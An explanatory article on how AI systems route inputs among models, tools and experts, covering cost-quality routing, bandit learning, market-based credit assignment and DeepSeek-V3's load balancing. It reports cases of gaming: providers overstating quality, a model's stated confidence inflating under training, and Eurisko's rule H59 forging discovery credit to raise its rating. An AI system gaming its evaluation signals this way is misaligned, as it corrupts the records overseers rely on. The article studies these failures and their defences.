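# How AI agents choose which models, modules and tools to use, and how those choices are gamed

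## What a router decides and what it goes by

Many AI systems use only some of their available components for each input. A large language model may contain hundreds of sub-networks and use only a handful of them for each word. A company may keep several models at different prices and send each question to one of them. An agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and can operate other software, may search the web before it answers or reply from what it learned in training. Engineers call this choice routing. They use it mostly to save money and time, and sometimes to get better answers, since different models fail on different questions.

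Suppose a traveller asks an airline's assistant whether tomorrow's flight to Lisbon is still on time, and what compensation a long delay would bring. Software first picks the model that will answer. That model then chooses whether to search the web, which it needs to do for the flight's status but perhaps not for the compensation rule. As the model writes, its layers may also pick a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, to process each token (a word or part of one), as DeepSeek-V3 does.

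A router chooses how to handle each input, and a candidate is anything it can choose: an expert within a model, a whole model, a tool, or answering without help. The survey *Doing More with Less* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues) distinguishes choices inside a model from choices between models. Inside a model, the experts and the mechanism that selects them are trained together, and the pool stays fixed once training ends. A router outside the model can consider price or waiting time, and its pool changes whenever a vendor adds or withdraws a candidate. For agents, a candidate is often a model paired with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its working memory. *HM-Router* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assembled 293 such pairs from 73 models and 25 harnesses, and found that the best model depended on the harness.

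A routing signal is any information a router uses to make its choice. The usual signals are predicted success and price, but a router can also use a model's stated confidence, the reward a candidate earned in the past, or a tool maker's description of its tool.

### The rule, with numbers

Most routers that weigh quality against cost follow some version of one rule. For an input x, choose the candidate i with the largest value of

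p_i(x) − λ·c_i

where p_i(x) is the estimated probability that candidate i gets x right, c_i is its cost, and λ, the cost weight, is the amount of predicted success the router gives up to save one unit of cost. Chen and colleagues use exactly this form, with the average cost of past runs standing in for c_i. Varangot-Reille and colleagues add a ceiling on what any one query may cost. If a right answer is worth V dollars and a wrong one nothing, λ is simply 1/V.

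Suppose a small model answers a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time at $0.001 a question, and a large one 92% of the time at $0.02. The large model costs $0.019 more per question and raises the chance of a right answer by 12 percentage points, so it is the better choice only if a right answer is worth more than $0.019 / 0.12, or about $0.16.

If the router's estimate for the small model drifts up to 90% while its real success rate stays at 80%, the large model's apparent advantage shrinks to 2 points and the threshold rises to 0.019/0.02, or $0.95. Every question worth between $0.16 and $0.95 then goes to the wrong model. For a question worth $0.50, the router computes a net value of $0.449 for the small model and $0.44 for the large one, so it picks the small one. The small model's true net value is $0.399, so the choice loses about four cents, twice the price of the large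 model's answer. An error of 10 points raised the threshold sixfold because the models were only 12 points apart. If the estimate passed 92%, the router would never pick the large model, whatever the question was worth.

Real price gaps are often narrower than this twentyfold one. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. A 1,000-token question costs $0.007 with Sol and $0.035 with Astra if both answer in 500 tokens. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, tokens used for built-in tools are billed at the chosen model's rate, so the price of a tool call also depends partly on the model.

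### When the signals arrive

A router that decides before any candidate runs has only the question and any record it keeps of the candidates to go by. This is fast and cheap because no candidate has to answer first. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) contrasts this with a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one if the answer looks too weak, for instance when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. A cascade has an actual answer to go by, but rejected answers still add cost and time. In the example above, an escalated question costs $0.021 and takes the time of two replies.

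For agents, a router can also decide partway through a task, using information that emerges as the work proceeds. Two bug reports can read much alike even when one requires fixing a typing error and the other requires rebuilding several modules. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a cheap model work on a programming task for a few turns. A second model, trained for the purpose, reads the transcript and estimates whether the cheap model will finish the job. If the estimate clears a threshold, the cheap model continues; otherwise an expensive model starts afresh from the original report. The expensive model does not get the transcript, because strong models that read a weaker model's reasoning tend to repeat its mistakes.

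Son and colleagues prove that an ideal router never does worse with the transcript than with the report alone, because the transcript contains the report and the router can ignore the rest. The theorem assumes correct probabilities and leaves out the cost of the exploratory turns, which adds to the cost of every escalated run. Their experiments include that cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the expensive one, the router scored 0.78 on a scale where 0 means merely mixing the two models and 1 means matching the expensive model's success at the cheap model's cost. That was about 15 points better than the same router without the exploratory turns.

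Business Standard's *AI agents are changing how companies choose* describes NVIDIA's NeMo Switchyard, commercial software that can switch models mid-task based on tool results and error messages. It keeps using the small model if the tests pass, and can return to the large one after a messy failure.

Later signals have a drawback that the theorem does not cover. Transcripts, confidence scores and error messages all come from the candidate or from something it has been working on. A router that waits for them gains information about the task, but the candidate can then influence the evidence behind the routing decision.

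The idea of weighing the value of further computation against its cost long predates language models. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to work by Matheson and by I. J. Good in 1968, and then to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's work on metareasoning around 1990. In that work, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the computation's cost, and a rational agent stops computing when no computation has positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applied the principle to language models, and *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) made the choice of what work to do next an explicit part of an agent.

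### Learning from one answer at a time

In ordinary use, the evidence for the estimates p_i(x) comes only from the model the router chooses for each question. When the router sends a question to the small model, it may get feedback on whether that model answered correctly, but it gets none on what the large model would have answered. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only the payout from the machine he has just played.

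Underestimates are usually harder to correct than overestimates. Suppose a few unlucky trials leave the large model with an estimate of 78%. It now looks worse than the small model as well as more expensive, so the router never calls it and gets no new results to correct the estimate. If the small model is instead overrated at 90%, the router sends it many questions, it fails on one in five, and its estimate falls back toward 80%, as long as someone grades the answers honestly. To correct underestimates, a router has to occasionally try candidates that look inferior and accept that some answers will be worse or more expensive.

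In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that most routers learn from tables recording how every model did on every question, and that no deployed system produces such tables. Their router, BaRP, learned only from the result of the model it chose. During training it chose at random from a probability distribution over the models, with a bonus for keeping the distribution spread out. In use, it stops exploring and takes the model with the highest probability. Over eight tasks BaRP averaged 70.8 points, against 60.6 for GraphRouter, a router trained on the full tables, and it did so at half GraphRouter's cost. Since GraphRouter had more information to learn from, BaRP's advantage must come from other differences in design, but the experiment does show that partial feedback can be enough to train a good router.

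*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much missing answers weaken the guarantee on a router's performance. It bounds the regret, which is the router's total shortfall against the best routing policy. With T questions, K models, prompts described by d numbers, and at most m graded observations allowed, the bound is d·T/√m if each observation reveals how all the models did, and d·T·√(K/m) if it reveals how only one did, leaving out logarithmic factors. With nine models, the second bound is three times as large as the first, and it would take nine times as many observations to make up the difference.

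Other work tries to make more use of existing data. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) uses past benchmark results to infer, from the chosen model's outcome, how related models would have done. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that learns from old logs in which one model answered each question. If the old system sent all the hard questions to the large model, that model's raw success rate will look misleadingly poor, so the method corrects for how the old system assigned questions.

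A company can also test alternative routes separately from everyday traffic. Abnormal's *How we cut our coding-agent costs by 68% with prompt-based routing* describes a language model that reads each request to the firm's coding agent and picks the model, the harness and the amount of reasoning. Separate campaigns try other routes, and a scheduled job compares the choices with each run's cost and duration. Average model cost per attempt fell by 68% and the median by 87%. However, an attempt is one execution of a request, whether or not it succeeds, so these figures don't measure how many attempts produced usable code.

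### The oracle, and how much of it is luck

Researchers usually judge a router by comparing it with an oracle, an imagined router that uses hindsight to pick a correct answer whenever at least one candidate gave one. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found the best of them 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle.

Even the best router could not close all of that gap, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. Chen (2026) works out the consequences in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* Suppose the small model from the earlier example has an 80% chance of getting a particular question right and the large model has a 92% chance. A router that must choose one model beforehand can't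 do better than 92%. The oracle gets credit if either model succeeds, which happens 98.4% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.08) if their failures are independent. With ten models that each have a 10% chance, the best single choice succeeds 10% of the time and the oracle 65%.

In practice, luck seems to explain less of the gap than real differences between models on particular questions do. Chen computed the bonus from luck for 11 open models on three sets of mathematics and science questions, assuming independence, and got 0.4, 3.5 and 5.1 percentage points. Lu and colleagues checked one of their benchmarks by using the majority result of ten tries instead of a single try, and about 93% of the gap remained. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) argues that an oracle gap shows that the candidates complement each other, but leaves open whether any rule could predict which of them will be right.

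The same comparison can be made for the choice of whether to use a tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had models describe people, places and other entities taken from real chats. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it decided for itself, searching in 32% of cases. A hindsight policy that searched in 39% of cases scored 0.94. The model searched almost as often as the hindsight policy but gained nothing over not searching at all, so the problem was its choice of when to search. Some of the 0.09 gap must be luck of the kind Chen describes, since GPT-5.5 ran with a good deal of randomness in its answers. Forced searches also did harm, worsening 32% of the answers where the open model GPT-OSS-120B already scored high on facts without searching.

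### Three ways to the same wrong number

The inflated 90% in the worked example could have come from honest error, outside manipulation or gaming from inside. In each case, the router computes the same threshold and misroutes the same questions.

A router can misjudge models without anyone cheating. The test questions may have been easier than the real ones, or there may have been too few of them. Lu and colleagues conclude that current routers mostly learn which models are good on average and miss what sets a particular question apart. On RouterBench, one of their five benchmarks, questions that only a few models could answer made up 13% of the total but accounted for 64% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. A router that picks the model with the highest of several noisy estimates will also tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. For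 11 models with 30 trial answers each, Chen calculates that this effect is at most 20 percentage points, though he considers that bound too loose to use for correcting actual figures. Because honest errors can make the chosen model look better than it is, an inflated estimate is only weak evidence of cheating.

Outside manipulation means that a user, a tool maker or some other third party changes a signal to change the router's choice. This is simplest when the interested party writes the signal itself. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten candidates whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Three of them overstated their quality by enough to top the list. A router that chose by claimed quality got an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality. The result depends on how many candidates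 overstate their quality and by how much. Choosing by claimed quality was worse than choosing at random in ten of 36 variations of the set-up. A trial with real Claude models pointed the same way, 8.9 against 9.3 on a ten-point scale, but it had only ten tasks.

One response is to measure quality independently, and another is to give providers a financial reason to report honestly. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) lets providers estimate their own models' ability but keeps a separate evaluator. It sets the terms so that honest reporting is a provider's best strategy, under stated assumptions about the errors of both providers and evaluator. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets payments so that a provider earns the most by reporting its true unit cost, whatever the other providers report.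 This guarantee covers c_i but not p_i.

Gaming from inside occurs when part of the system comes to score well on a signal without becoming more useful. Suppose a cascade tries the small model first and keeps its answer whenever its stated confidence is high, and training rewards the model for every answer kept. Training will then favour confident wording, and the model's stated confidence climbs to 90% while its accuracy stays at 80%. This can happen without any intent to game the signal.

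The right fix depends on the cause of the error. More graded answers will reduce an unintentional error. They help less when a provider can rewrite a description the day after the test, and they may make the error worse if the model has learned to produce whatever the grader rewards.

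## Eurisko: a rule that took credit for other rules' finds

Eurisko was a program that looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and wargames. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived the project in 1976 and described it in papers published in 1983. Eurisko rated its own rules by what they had found, and used the ratings to help decide what to run next. One rule reached nearly the highest possible rating without finding anything, which makes Eurisko an early case of a component gaming the system it belonged to.

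Lenat's previous program, AM, had explored mathematics with several hundred fixed rules of thumb. According to George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), 62.5% of AM's concepts were good at first, but the share fell below 10% as the program moved from set theory, which its rules suited, into arithmetic and number theory. Lenat wanted Eurisko to write new rules as it went along, so he stored its rules in the same form as its other concepts, which allowed rules to examine and change one another.

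### Worth and the agenda

That common form was the unit, a record with named slots. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) shows the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a wargame. Its slots give the gun's type, a pointer to its attack table, and who created the unit and when. Two slots hold ratings from 0 to 1000. Worth rates the gun as a weapon, and MyWorth rates how useful the unit has been to the program. Both began at 500. Worth fell to 100 because ships with enough armour proved immune to energy guns in repeated simulated battles. MyWorth fell to 400 after Eurisko spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and gained little from it.

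Eurisko ran three nested loops. The outer loop picked a topic, such as games, the middle loop picked a task within that topic, and the inner loop picked the rules to run. A log from March 1981 in a public archive of Stanford computer files, SAILDART (1981), shows part of this process for one task. Together with Lenat's description, it gives the following cycle:

1. Eurisko took the task with the highest rating from the topic's agenda, a ranked list of things to do. Each rating came from the reasons for doing the task. Since reasons can go out of date, Eurisko recalculated the top rating and put the task back if it now fell below the next one. Task 19 in the log had a rating of 782 and called for narrower versions of a rule named H1.
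2. It gathered the rules attached to the subject of the task, or to more general concepts above it, and set limits on time and memory. Other things being equal, it preferred rules that were more specific, ran faster or had a higher Worth.
3. It ran the rules. In task 19 they rewrote the part of H1 that proposes conjectures and stored the result as a new rule, H1-1. One of the log's two reasons for choosing that part was its high worth.
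4. It reviewed the outcome and recorded the time, the memory and any new units. It then added tasks to collect data about the new units, and the loop began again. A task that failed usually went back on the agenda along with others that might help it succeed later.

A rule gained Worth when something it had created proved valuable, so Eurisko had to record which rule had created what. This is an example of credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier steps deserve credit for a good result. In Eurisko the credit served as a routing signal, because rules with more of it had higher priority to run next.

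Eurisko could correct itself when its records were accurate. A rule called H12 had a good history, so Eurisko tried a broader version that required only one of H12's conditions to hold instead of all. The new version came up as possibly relevant much more often but was truly relevant in no additional cases, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko also wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It followed each one only part of the time, tracked the results, and eventually kept one rule and a variant of another.

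### What H59 changed

H59 was one of the first rules that Eurisko produced. Its Worth quickly rose to 999, and at first Lenat could not see why. He monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture had high worth, H59 added its own name as a discoverer. In Johnson's slightly different account, the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in the slots that recorded their creators.

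H59 put its name on a conjecture that other rules had produced, and Eurisko's ordinary bookkeeping raised H59's Worth as a result. H59 therefore never had to write the number 999 itself, and the conjecture's own rating could be accurate.

More evidence would not have corrected this error, as it can when a router overrates a small model, because H59's rating rose with each new success by another rule. Lenat does not report how much computing time H59 took up, but its Worth would have given it an advantage whenever rules competed to run. Eurisko also had a rule that recommended generalizing whatever had succeeded many times, so H59 could have become the basis for new rules.

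Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This went against his original plan, in which Eurisko would improve even the code that controlled its loops, but by his own account every attempt at that had ended in bugs.

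Another faulty rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. Eurisko chose that rule as one of the first to delete, which ended the problem without a safeguard.

### How much of the record stands

The story of H59 comes from Lenat. Johnson interviewed him but names no other witness. For decades outsiders could not check the program, because Lenat had not released the code and later said he had kept no copy. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, recounts how the files turned up in the Stanford archive after his death. Another enthusiast, seveno4, has published *EURISKO*, a version that runs on a revival of the original programming system. The code confirms that Eurisko existed and worked, but it can't show how much Eurisko discovered without help.

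That question matters most for the wargame that made Eurisko famous, Traveller's Trillion Credit Squadron. Players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits and then fight with it. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, and Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computer time to simulate battles. Each morning he deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked, so some of the rules' Worth came from him.

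The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with missiles. Opponents typically brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each. Eurisko's fleet usually lost about half its ships and destroyed all of the enemy's. The program also exploited oddities in the rules. For example, one hit on a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, enough to run the ship at full strength. Lenat readily acknowledged that such finds were loopholes with little application to real naval design.

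There is good evidence for the 1981 win. Players in a 1995 mailing-list exchange (Munn, Clark and colleagues, *HG Starships*) pointed out that the game's own magazine printed the fleet, though it did not mention a computer. But Lenat overstated the result when he said it made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States. *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, lists three such tournaments that year, with three winners and no play-off.

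The 1982 win is harder to check because the evidence for it is largely Lenat's own account. He reports that the organisers changed the rules and that Eurisko won again with a fast, unarmoured fleet. Players in Pete's forum thread *CT Only* could not establish exactly which rules changed or find the design of the second fleet. *Note to Self* could not find the design either.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that 40% is too high, because Lenat was promoting his software and may have used it mainly for tedious simulations. Lenat wrote in his own paper that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, so a player could apparently reach the same basic idea without Eurisko. In mathematics, Lenat reported no powerful new rules specific to set theory or number theory. According to *Lenat's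 creativity* (1993), he later concluded that both AM and Eurisko failed as systems for creative discovery.

These doubts weaken Eurisko's reputation as an independent discoverer much more than they weaken the lesson of H59. Any program that rewards rules for authorship and lets them edit the record of authorship can be gamed in the same way.

### Making rules pay for credit

Protecting the records stops rules from forging them, but it doesn't settle how to divide credit among rules that contributed to the same result. John Holland's bucket brigade (Holland, 1985) divides it through payments between rules, which communicate by posting messages. When the current messages satisfy a rule's conditions, the rule bids for the right to act. The size of the bid depends on the rule's strength, a running balance of what it has earned and paid. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules whose messages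 it used. It then posts its own message and can collect payment from the rules that win the next step by using it.

If the winning rule bids b and n rules posted messages that satisfied its conditions, each of those n rules gains b/n in strength. Only the rules that are active when the system reaches its goal receive a reward from outside. Over repeated runs, though, that reward reaches the rules that set up the success, because later rules pass strength back to earlier ones. A rule survives only if it gains at least as much strength as it gives up.

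*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* points out that Holland's scheme did not conserve money, so money could appear from nothing. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with adding conservation and Eric Baum with strictly enforcing property rights. In Baum's system, the Hayek machine, one agent at a time owns the right to act on the world, and the next agent must buy it. An agent that runs out of money disappears. *Stochastic Market Games* (2022) explains that a successful agent can invest in offspring and share their profits. An agent can therefore earn from another agent's work only after risking its own money on it.

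Prices also help determine which agent acts. In Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, the price of an agent's turn comes to estimate the future reward from using that agent, and the agent with the highest estimate acts next. This resembles a router that selects candidates based on their claims about their own quality, except that an agent has to pay the price it names. In Prakash's simulation, the ten model providers could exaggerate without penalty.

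*Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that Hayek solved harder block-stacking puzzles than any earlier learning program. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar economy of AI agents that bid for control and pay one another. The tasks tried included mathematics, finance and hardware design, according to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*.

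An example shows how conserved payments deal with an agent that contributes nothing. Suppose agent A prepares a problem and agent B solves it. A pays 30 credits for the right to start, B pays A 60 to take over, and the outside world pays B 100 for the solution. Each round, A gains 30 credits and B gains 40.

Another agent, F, changes nothing when it acts. To get between A and B it must outbid B, so it pays A 61 credits. F leaves the problem as A left it, so B still offers only 60. F loses one credit a round, and if it starts with 20, it is bankrupt after 20 rounds. Adding its name to B's solution, as H59 did, would earn F nothing, because the money goes to whoever sells the right to act.

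In Holland's version, F can do better by posting the same message as A at the same time. B's 60 credits are then split between A and F. If F bid 20 to act, it makes a profit of 10 from a redundant message.

| Credits gained or lost per round | A | B | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B alone | +30 | +40 | none |
| F buys from A and resells to B | +31 | +40 | −1 |
| F posts the same message as A | 0 | +40 | +10 |

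A's lost income also weakens its later bids, so a useful rule may lose its turn to a worse one. Hayek prevents this sharing by having a single owner, so only one agent has anything to sell.

Agents can still freeload in Hayek while prices are unsettled. If B offers 50 at one step and 70 at the next, F can buy at 51 and resell at 70 without doing any work. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* describes a later design using Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The design comes with a proof that the market produces the best overall policy at an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. However, *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that competition between learning agents makes equilibria hard to characterize.

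A market needs protected code, as Eurisko did, because an agent that could edit its own balance could give itself credits without earning them from customers. Conserving money also governs only how agents divide it once it arrives. If customers outside the market pay 100 credits for a wrong answer that looks right, or pay for every tool call whether or not the task needs it, the agents responsible will profit and outlast more useful ones.

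## DeepSeek-V3: choosing experts inside one network

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It uses 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token. Most of the others belong to experts that the model's routers did not select for that token. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model store a lot of information while keeping the computation per token low.

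The design has a weakness that resembles Eurisko's. An expert that runs often early in training learns more and then runs even more often. If nothing corrects this, training tends to settle on a few experts and leave the rest nearly useless. DeepSeek corrects it by adding a small number to each expert's score.

### How a layer picks its experts

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary layer, one part gathers information from other tokens, and another, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many and adds a router.

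When a token reaches the layer, it is a list of numbers, x, that represents the token and some of its context. For each expert i, the router has learned a list of the same length, e_i. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the layer then takes three steps:

1. It scores every expert: s_i = σ(x·e_i). The product x·e_i is large when the two lists match well, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
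2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores and runs only those. Engineers call this top-k gating.
3. It mixes their outputs. Each selected expert gets the weight g_i = s_i / (sum of the selected scores), and the layer's output is x + S(x) + Σ g_i·E_i(x), where E_i(x) is the output of expert i.

S is a shared expert, which runs for every token. Each of these layers in DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert and 256 others, and the router selects eight of the others for each token. The first three of the model's 61 layers have no router, so each token passes through 58 routers.

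These routers differ from the rule p_i(x) − λ·c_i in two ways. The 256 experts are all the same size, so cost gives no reason to prefer one. And s_i doesn't estimate a probability of success, because nobody grades the experts individually. The router learns through the mixing weights. If giving a selected expert more weight would have improved the model's prediction of the next token, training raises that expert's score. As *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) points out, a router with no balancing loss learns only from the experts it selected.

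Earlier designs used a softmax, which turns the raw scores h_i into probabilities that add up to one: p_i = exp(h_i) / Σ exp(h_j). Researchers at first thought that k had to be at least two so that the router could compare experts. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) showed that one is enough. The router can still learn because the layer multiplies the chosen expert's output by that expert's probability, p_i.

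### Why a few experts take over

All the experts start with random parameters, so none is any good at first. Suppose chance gives expert A slightly higher scores than expert B on the first batches of text. Only A runs, so only A improves with training. A is then better than B on the next batch, and the router learns to score it even higher. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports that the routers converged on the same few experts and describes the imbalance as self-reinforcing.

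A router that underrates a large model and never calls it has a similar problem, but the model remains just as capable. An expert that the router rarely chooses gets too little training to become good, so its low score turns out to be correct.

Shazeer and colleagues measured the damage from collapse in a model with 256 experts that used four for each word. Without balancing, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load and processed about 28% of all words. The model's perplexity was 39.8, against 35.6 with balancing. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 40 is as uncertain as if it were guessing evenly among 40 words.) A balanced model with only 32 experts reached 39.7, so collapse had erased the whole benefit of having eight times as many experts.

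Uneven loads also waste hardware. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and the chips with little to do have to wait for the busiest one.

### Adding a balancing loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the next token. The older remedy for collapse adds a second term to the loss, which grows when the router uses the experts unevenly. Shazeer and colleagues added two such terms, one for the total mixing weight each expert received and one for the number of words, since an expert can get many words with tiny weights. Fedus and colleagues reduced this to a single formula:

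balancing loss = α · N · Σ f_i · P_i

Here N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gave that expert, and α sets the strength of the term. With four experts used equally, N · Σ f_i · P_i equals 1. If every token goes to one expert, with an average probability of 0.7, it equals 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. Training can reduce the term by lowering P_i, and the pressure to do so is strongest for the experts with the largest f_i. It can't adjust f_i smoothly, because the router either picks an expert or doesn't.

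Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main task. They also capped the number of tokens each expert could take in a batch. Tokens over the cap, typically fewer than 1%, skipped the experts and went to the next layer.

The two parts of the loss can push the same parameters in opposite directions. If a busy expert is the best one for a token, the prediction loss makes the router more likely to choose it, while the balancing loss makes that less likely. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried balancing-loss strengths from zero to 0.01. Weak settings left the load badly uneven, and strong ones made predictions notably worse.

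Balancing the load across experts doesn't always visibly hurt performance. In the 2017 experiments, raising the weights of both balancing terms from 0.01 to 1 left perplexity at 35.7. The size of the effect must therefore depend on the model and on exactly what the loss penalizes.

### A bias for each expert

Wang and colleagues, some of whom worked at DeepSeek, took balancing out of the loss entirely, and DeepSeek-V3 adopted their method as its main way of balancing. Each expert gets a bias, b_i, which starts at zero. The router selects the k experts with the highest values of s_i + b_i, but it still calculates the mixing weights from s_i alone. After each batch, the training program counts how many tokens each expert received and updates the biases:

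b_i ← b_i + γ · sign(average load − load of expert i)

The training procedure lowers an overloaded expert's bias by a fixed step γ, raises an underused expert's bias by the same step, and leaves the bias unchanged when an expert's load is exactly average. This steers tokens away from busy experts and toward idle ones. DeepSeek used a step of 0.001 for most of the training run and froze the biases for the last 500 billion of its 14.8 trillion tokens.

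This example has four experts, A to D, with k = 2 and four tokens per batch. The router makes eight selections per batch, so the average load is two per expert. To keep the example short, the step is 0.05 and every batch contains the same four tokens with the same scores.

| Token | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Experts chosen at first | After one update | After two updates |
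|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.59 | A, B | A, D | A, D |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.35 | A, B | B, C | B, C |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 | A, B | A, D | C, D |

At first every token goes to experts A and B, so they have four tokens each and C and D have none. The first update sets the biases of A and B to −0.05 and those of C and D to +0.05. For token 2, B's score with the bias added is now 0.61 and D's is 0.64, so the token goes to D instead of B.

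The loads are now three for A, two for B, one for C and two for D. Only A and C differ from the average of two, so the second update lowers A's bias to −0.10 and raises C's to +0.10. Token 4's adjusted scores are now 0.64 for A and 0.71 for C, so it moves from A to C. Every expert now has two tokens, so the biases stop changing.

In practice, the tokens differ from batch to batch. If the next batch had two copies of token 1 and no token 3, A would get three tokens and C only one, and their biases would move another step apart.

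The bias changes which experts run for token 4, but not how the layer mixes their outputs. The mixing weights use the router's scores without the bias, so C gets 0.61/1.28, or about 48%, and D gets 0.67/1.28, or about 52%. Token 4 still goes to the two experts that the router scored lowest for it. In a real training run, C and D would now learn from tokens like this one and might become good at them, which is the purpose of balancing.

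The method counts loads only in past batches. If the router balanced the text it was currently processing, later tokens could affect which experts handled earlier ones, which would leak information about the words the model was supposed to predict. A method called Expert Choice, in which each expert picks its own tokens, has this problem, though it balances loads perfectly. For a model with nine layers and 16 experts, of which each token uses two on average, Wang and colleagues calculate that the assignments could leak about 50 bits per token. Fifteen bits are enough to identify any token in their 32,000-token vocabulary. A model could therefore do well in training by using the leaked information, then do worse when generating new text.

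### How much the bias helps

Wang and colleagues' method cut perplexity by less than 1%, from 9.56 to 9.50 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 7.97 to 7.92 in one with 3 billion. It improved balance much more. The busiest expert's load fell from 72% above the average to 4% above it in the smaller model, and from 52% to 4% in the larger one.

DeepSeek repeated the comparison at a larger scale, with pairs of models that differed only in how they balanced the load. In a pair with 229 billion parameters each, the bias method raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, and on the programming test HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 68.3 to 67.2. The bias method gave higher scores on most tests, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain there is ten problems.

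Another experiment in the same report casts doubt on the usual explanation for these gains. DeepSeek's balancing loss had measured how evenly experts were used within each text. The researchers also tried a loss that measured this over a whole batch of texts. In 1-billion-parameter models, the loss on new text was 2.258 with balancing within each text, 2.253 with the bias method, and 2.253 with the batch-wide balancing loss. The bias method and the batch-wide loss also tied in 3-billion-parameter models.

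The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from a looser balancing requirement. A per-text rule makes the router spread a legal contract over all the experts, even if a few of them suit contracts best. A batch-wide rule lets the contract use those few, as long as other texts use the others. Wang and colleagues had also compared their bias with a per-text loss, so their experiment can't show that the conflict between the two losses caused the difference.

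DeepSeek-V3 still has a very weak balancing loss within each text to prevent extreme imbalance. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore corrects the common claim that the model has no balancing loss.

### What newer models do

Several large models of 2026 keep the bias but change the details. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that, like DeepSeek-V3, combines the bias with a slight balancing loss within each text, but uses a different function in place of σ. The new model also has experts in its first few layers, where DeepSeek-V3 had ordinary feed-forward networks. Those layers use hash routing, in which a fixed formula assigns experts by the token's identity alone. A word like "bank" therefore goes to the same experts in those layers whether the text is about rivers or money, and only later layers can choose experts by context.

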